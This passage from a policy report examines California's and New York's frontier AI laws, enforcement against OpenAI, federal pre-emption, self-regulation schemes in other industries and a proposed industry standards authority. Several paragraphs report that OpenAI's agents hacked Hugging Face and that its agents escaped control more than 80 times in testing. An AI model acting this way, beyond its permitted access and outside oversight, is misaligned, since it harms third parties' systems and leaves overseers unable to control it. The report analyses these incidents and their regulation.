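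| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Registration and fees | None | A disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and a company can file it without showing that its models are safe. The department's power to write rules could matter more. MultiState reports that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so New York could require more detail without passing another law.

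### What the statutes add to the Seoul promises, and what they leave out

Many of the ten subjects in a California framework also appear in the commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024. The table compares four of those commitments with the statute.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | California act |
|---|---|---|
| Following the framework | Companies promise to follow it, with no penalty | Large developers must "comply with" it, or face a penalty |
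| Reporting on a new model | Public reporting, with no fixed date | A summary of risk assessments and their results, by the day of deployment |
| Outside testers | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Describe the approach to outside assessment, and report how far outsiders took part for each model |
| Intolerable risk | Set a threshold and hold back a model that exceeds it | Describe the company's thresholds and safeguards |

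The reporting rule would probably have settled the dispute over Google's "preview" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the California act, a company deploys a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the third party is mainly developing or evaluating the model. That exception would hardly cover a release to the general public.

The California and New York laws require less on intolerable risk than the voluntary Seoul promise did. Neither sets a level of acceptable risk or requires a company to promise to hold back a dangerous model, so how strict the duty is depends on what each company chooses to write in its framework. A developer could publish a framework with a very high threshold, follow it faithfully, describe it honestly and comply with both laws. But if its framework includes the Seoul promise, either state can penalise the company for breaking it.

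Neither act requires an independent audit, and neither gives an official the power to approve a model before release.

### Did the voluntary frameworks lead to the law?

The legislature gave a partial answer in the act. It found that frameworks were already an industry best practice, but an inconsistent one, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. Legislators thus used the voluntary practice as evidence that a duty was feasible, and its inconsistency as the reason to create one. Defenders of voluntary forums expect such forums to prepare the way for law in this manner.

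New York's legislature made the same finding in almost the same words in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). New York was copying California, so its finding isn't independent confirmation. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The finding attributes the practice of publishing frameworks to companies, however, not to any forum. The California act mentions neither the Seoul summit nor the White House pledges. Three leading developers had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so legislators could have written the practice into law without Seoul. But seven signatories published their first framework after the summit, and without them legislators would have found it harder to describe frameworks as an industry practice. It is plausible that the summit contributed indirectly,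 though no legislator has said so.

Another, more political explanation is that frameworks were what remained acceptable after more demanding ideas had failed. California's legislature was considering mandatory rules in the same 2024 session in which companies signed in Seoul, so the idea of regulating did not have to come from the summit. In the act, legislators credited the governor's working group with "sound principles", and that group existed because Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill.

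OpenAI's conduct fits this account better. It opposed SB 53 although it already had a framework. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face. This accident seems to have changed OpenAI's public position more than two years of voluntary commitments did.

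There is good evidence that company practice shaped the law's contents, but much weaker evidence that it caused the law to pass. Company practice may also have made the law milder. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained to Fortune (2026) about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He summed up the requirement as adopting a voluntary plan of the company's choice and being honest about it.

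### When a company weakens its framework

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. In February 2027 a rival launches a better model, and the developer wants to release its own on 1 March, before the biologists have tested it.

Before the statute, a company could change its safety framework without disclosing the change. The Seoul commitments asked companies to publish changes and their reasons, but nobody could penalise a company that didn't.

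Under the California act, a company that released the model while the old promise was still in its framework would violate its duty to comply with that framework. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Falsely claiming to have followed the framework would be a further violation.

The company would be safer rewriting the framework before the release. If it drops the promise on 20 February, it has until 22 March to publish the new version with a justification. The act doesn't specify that a change takes effect only on publication, so the company could argue that its 1 March release was lawful. It would still have to report by 1 March how far outside evaluators had taken part, which would show that none had.

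The act sets no standard for the justification, so "Our competitors do not do this" would apparently be enough. The state can punish a company for weakening its framework only if the company hides the change. New York has the same 30-day rule.

A company may also put its most ambitious promises in a different document, as Anthropic does. The company could then argue that only its compliance framework is enforceable, but a court might disagree, because the act defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Either way, companies have a reason to promise less, because the act penalises them for breaking their promises.

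### Enforcement and the lawsuit against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules first. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. In September the group made a second complaint, about the Astra models, this time over missing documents, which are the easiest kind of breach to prove under the act. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so.

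Attorney General Rob Bonta's largest action so far relies on laws other than SB 53. After an investigation and a subpoena in September, he sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The cited laws apply to businesses of every kind.

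The act's definitions help explain why. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener considers the omission a mistake. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt, and the hack caused no reported injuries. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If nobody was hurt in those cases either, most would probably not have been reportable.

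Prosecutors could still, in principle, use a breach of SB 53 to support their claim, because the unfair competition law also covers unlawful practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would resemble a breach of SB 53 if those policies were in its published framework.

The suit will also test whether deception law can enforce voluntary safety promises, as lawyers suggested after the White House pledges of 2023. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Giving up those profits could cost the company far more than a $1 million penalty. OpenAI told Boone that the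 suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

A public interest law non-profit has sued OpenAI over the same hack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The non-profit can't collect SB 53's penalties, because only the Attorney General may seek them.

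### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override (pre-empt) state law, and the California act does not apply where Congress has done so. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to ban such laws, this time through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

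President Trump then turned to an executive order. Issued on 11 December 2025, it told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal move since then, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order does not repeal any state law, but lawsuits could still delay enforcement.

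In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The suspension would presumably cover both frontier acts. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

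The exchange would not obviously weaken safety rules, since it would bring in the regular audits that both states gave up. Its effect would depend largely on who chose the auditors and what happened after a bad audit. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a developer could meet most of the requirements of both with a single framework. That makes the usual case for pre-emption, that companies can't follow "50 discordant State" standards, as Trump's order called them, weak here.

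## Why some forums lead to enforceable rules: explanations and evidence from other industries

California turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty, but it left out the promise companies had made in Seoul to hold back a model that is too dangerous. This outcome fits both the view that voluntary forums are a first step towards law and the view that they are a way to weaken it. The AI forums are too few and too recent to show which view is right. Chemicals, diamonds and clothing had voluntary or mixed schemes earlier, and researchers have measured the results of some of them.

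### Two explanations and what would count against them

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who also worked on the three legalization scales, made the case for soft law in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). A party that would refuse a binding rule may accept a looser one and learn what compliance involves by trying it. By the time anyone proposes a firmer rule, the parties share a vocabulary and know roughly what they would be agreeing to. Abbott and Snidal did not think soft law must always harden, and sometimes considered it a better final outcome than hard law.

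Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, note that advocates similarly expect international technical standards for AI to spell out what national rules require. They add that it is far from clear what to standardise, when, or who should do it.

The opposing explanation is usually called "ethics washing". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase in a 2019 newspaper article about the EU's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines contained none.

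Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a more general version in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). He distinguished three possible outcomes: no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments without hurting profits much, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans a technology. In his view, technology companies promoted ethics forums to get one of the first two and avoid the last.

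Ochigame's version is harder to refute than the slogan because it predicts mild laws as well as no laws, so California's disclosure act is not evidence against it. A restrictive law would be evidence against it if companies had opposed the law and its content still came from a forum they belonged to. Ochigame's version would also be weakened if voluntary pledges left the demand for regulation unchanged. The soft-law explanation would be weakened if legislators borrowed nothing from the forums or cited existing pledges as a reason to wait.

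Metzinger's own example turned out to be ambiguous. In June 2019, a few months after publishing the guidelines, the same expert group recommended banning the use of AI to score individuals on a mass scale. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans social scoring and mentions the group's guidelines in its recitals. However, the Act exempts military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested the washing explanation more directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They ran survey experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, some of whom read that companies had adopted a modest voluntary programme. In all three groups, those who read this were less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is good evidence that pledges can weaken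 the demand for law, though the experiments did not measure whether legislators voted differently as a result.

In the United States, the pledges of 2026 have not had that effect so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three congressional proposals under discussion by early December, ten weeks after the White House accord. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. But AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that year, and anger over those incidents may have outweighed any calming effect of the accord.

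### Members and non-members in the chemical industry

A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and required its members to take part. As with the AI pledges, companies promised to behave better and faced no penalty if they didn't, though Responsible Care was an industry scheme rather than a multistakeholder body.

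Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using a kind of data that nobody has for AI. American law had required large plants to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s, whether or not the owner belonged to the association. So they could follow more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, weight each chemical by its toxicity, and compare each plant with others of similar size in the same business.

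Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Pollution fell across the industry during those years, so someone who looked only at members could easily have credited the program with the decline. Most counts of what AI companies did after signing a pledge are open to the same mistake, because they cover only signatories.

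Members and non-members may have differed in other ways, though. Companies with a worse pollution problem, for instance, had more reason to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They estimated that members' plants had raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The correction made the programme look worse, although it depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

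King and Lenox blamed opportunism. A company could enjoy the reputation of Responsible Care without paying for cleaner plants, because the association did not punish members that fell short. The association began requiring outside certification after the years both studies cover.

Self-regulation works better where inspectors are active. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined American factories covered by the Clean Air Act. Companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat. This suggests that a credible threat of law can get a company to sign a commitment but isn't enough without inspections afterwards.

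### Forty initiatives and one resignation

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a Harvard human rights clinic, spent a decade studying multistakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies on human rights. Its 2020 report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, covered 40 of them, in fields from forestry to internet privacy. It concluded that the initiatives were useful places for companies and critics to talk and learn, but did not reliably detect abuses, hold companies to account or give victims a remedy.

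One of its explanations was that the people at risk had little say. Only 13% of the initiatives, or about five, had members of affected communities on their governing bodies. Professional campaign groups had seats more often, but they had far less money than the companies and could rarely force a decision.

*Not Fit-for-Purpose* mainly examined how the initiatives worked. Unlike King and Lenox's study, it did not compare companies inside them with similar companies outside, so it can't establish that a given company would have behaved the same without its initiative. Its finding about remedies is more secure, because an initiative's rules show whether a victim has anywhere to complain.

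In the internet industry, the Global Network Initiative had much of what critics of the Partnership on AI wanted. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo set it up in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand data or censorship. Companies hold half the seats on its board, and the other groups share the rest. Independent assessors review each company, and the board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the initiative's principles.

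New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left the network in February 2016. The immediate dispute was over terms for admitting telecom companies, which the center called premature. The center's directors also complained that the network lacked resources, staff, governance structures and a shared vision, according to extracts from their letter published as *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (Labowitz and Posner, 2016). They wanted "a credible and transparent system for evaluating company compliance", and saw "insufficient appetite" among the board and members for fixing these problems.

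One academic member resigned, while other members, including Human Rights Watch, stayed. But Labowitz and Posner said at the time that they objected to the network's assessment process, which was supposed to distinguish it from a discussion club. Each company chose its own assessor from an approved list, and the board that judged the results included the company's peers. In 2014 that board had found all three founding companies compliant. The center did not find the result credible, even though the network used outside assessors and gave civil society votes.

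### Diamonds and garment factories

In the late 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone were funding their wars with diamonds. Governments, the diamond industry and campaign groups such as Global Witness began talks in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000, and the scheme they designed, the Kimberley Process, started in 2003. Each shipment of rough diamonds needs a government certificate that it is free of conflict diamonds, and participating countries may trade rough diamonds only with one another.

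The Kimberley document gets its force from the laws that participating countries passed to carry it out, since it is not a treaty. In the United States, the Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003 bans diamond imports from outside the scheme. It set a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation and a prison sentence of up to ten years for individuals who broke the law deliberately. Customs can also seize diamonds that arrive without a certificate.

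The participating countries also used their power to exclude, removing the Republic of Congo in 2004 because it was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. Its dealers lost legal access to nearly every important market, and the participants did not readmit the country until 2007, after it tightened its controls. No AI company has lost anything comparable for missing a deadline or dropping a promise.

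But Kimberley enforces a narrow rule. It defined conflict diamonds as stones that rebels use to fund wars against legitimate governments, which left out violence by governments. The definition therefore did not cover stones from the Marange diamond fields in Zimbabwe, where security forces killed miners in 2008. The participating governments decide by consensus, while industry and civil society attend as observers without a vote. The governments approved exports from Marange in 2011, and Global Witness, which had helped to start the scheme, resigned that December.

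One clothing industry agreement gave campaigners a vote and set rules that brands had to follow. The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee. Independent engineers inspected the factories, and brands had to stop buying from any that refused to make repairs.

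The Accord was also a contract. Joining was voluntary, but if a brand broke its promises, a union could take it to arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. Unions brought two cases, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle. By the definition this report applies to AI companies, the brands had made a binding commitment, and it didn't require a law written specifically for it.

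### Which causes hold up

The table compares the four schemes on the features that people most often credit with making voluntary promises enforceable.

| | Responsible Care, to 1996 | Global Network Initiative, to 2016 | Kimberley Process | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | None required | Assessors whom the companies choose | Review visits by other participants | Independent engineers |
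| Penalty for members | None in practice | Loss of membership | Removal from the scheme | Arbitration and damages |
| Who shuts out those that refuse to comply? | Nobody | Nobody | Customs authorities | Brands, which stop buying |
| Civil society vote | No | Yes | No | Yes, through unions |
| Enforceable in court? | No | No | Yes, under national law | Yes, as a contract |

The clearest difference is exclusion from a market. In both enforceable schemes, others refuse to trade with a business that breaks the rules, so it loses money. Expulsion alone is a weak penalty, because a company that loses only its membership can carry on selling. Baidu's departure from the Partnership on AI, for example, did not close any market to it.

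Civil society apparently does not need a vote for a scheme to be enforceable, because the Kimberley Process enforced its rules without giving it one. A vote may matter more for what the rules cover. The unions in Bangladesh got rules that protected workers, while campaigners at Kimberley could not get the definition of conflict diamonds widened to include the abuses in Marange. Civil society did have votes in the Global Network Initiative, but the initiative had no way to impose serious consequences for a breach.

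Independent auditors help only if they have a reason to be honest, and an experiment in Gujarat, India, tested this. Factories there were required to have private auditors measure their pollution, and they chose and paid those auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this for a random half of 473 factories. Those factories were assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

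This result bears directly on the White House accord, because its six signatories are about to hire auditors. In early December they set themselves deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January, each is to have minimum standards for its controls in place and aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The dates are a clear improvement on the September text. But the pledges are still voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories used to do.

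The evidence on the threat of law is more mixed, but existing law enforced by inspectors seems to be more effective than the prospect of new law. The EU's code of practice became detailed once companies knew the AI Act would apply to them anyway, and Short and Toffel found that close supervision helps. Chemical companies feared new regulation after Bhopal, but the programme they created did not make their plants cleaner than their rivals'.

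Four schemes are too few to prove any of this, especially since they are famous partly because of how they turned out. It is also easier to block trade in a physical product like diamonds, which customs officers can hold at the border, than access to a foreign AI model, which users can reach over the internet.

### The AI companies' plan for a self-regulator

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and punishes those who break them.

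FINRA is an industry-funded regulator whose members obey it. It can fine, suspend or expel a brokerage, and the power behind those penalties comes from Congress. Federal securities law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the one they join. A firm that FINRA expels therefore can't legally stay in the business.

In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA has no authority to sue for unpaid fines. But if a broker refuses to pay a $50,000 fine for making needless trades in a client's account, FINRA can bar her until she pays. No member firm may employ her as a broker while she is barred, so she has to pay to keep her career.

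The government also supervises FINRA closely through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, because a private body should not have that power without supervision. A similar body for AI would need a law to back it and a government agency to supervise it.

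The July proposal outlined both. Under the plan described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell the model in the United States. That requirement would have served the same purpose as FINRA's compulsory membership. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would oversee the body and is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. AI models are not securities, so it is doubtful how far that authority would extend to them without a new law.

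By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead without the government on a safety group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

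A longer Chinese account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stalemate to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. According to the same account, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety incidents
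- work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
- accredit auditors.

It was undecided how membership would work and whether the authority would run tests itself, as the Commerce Department's AI centre already does. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be included in the first round.

Some of the plan would be valuable even without penalties. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' claims about safety and security. Accredited auditors working to a common standard would partly solve this problem, and a shared definition of an incident would also help. But as reported, the plan gives the authority no way to punish a developer that ignores it. If the authority expelled a company for skipping a test, the company could still release the model immediately.

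The companies could close part of this gap themselves by signing a contract like the Bangladesh Accord, with arbitration and agreed damages for a member that skips a test. Large customers could also refuse to buy models that lack the authority's approval. There is no report that the three companies plan either step, and a contract would not bind a developer that never joined. An agreement among three leading companies to shut out a rival could also break competition law.

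Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. His worry is that companies could use strict rules against their rivals, which differs from ethics washing, where companies use weak rules to avoid regulation. Hassabis had suggested putting independent experts and people from the open-source community on the board, which would help if they had enough votes to block a rule.

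Funding is another weak point, since Hassabis wanted most of it to come from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Its experts recommend that AI companies not fund the writing of safety standards, although they could fund shared testing tools. They also point out that evaluators now need the developer's agreement for each release they examine.

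The leaders of two of the three companies had asked for government power, so it would be too cynical to treat the plan simply as a way to avoid law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Hassabis wanted federal oversight. The opposition reported in September came mainly from companies outside the plan. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against it. Still, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations in response to public worry without solving the problem.

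By early December there were no reports that the companies' authority had launched. The bills then before Congress could give it the legal backing it lacks, or leave it with little to do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent organisations to check models, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Auditors accredited by the authority might qualify for that work if the regulator accepted them. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
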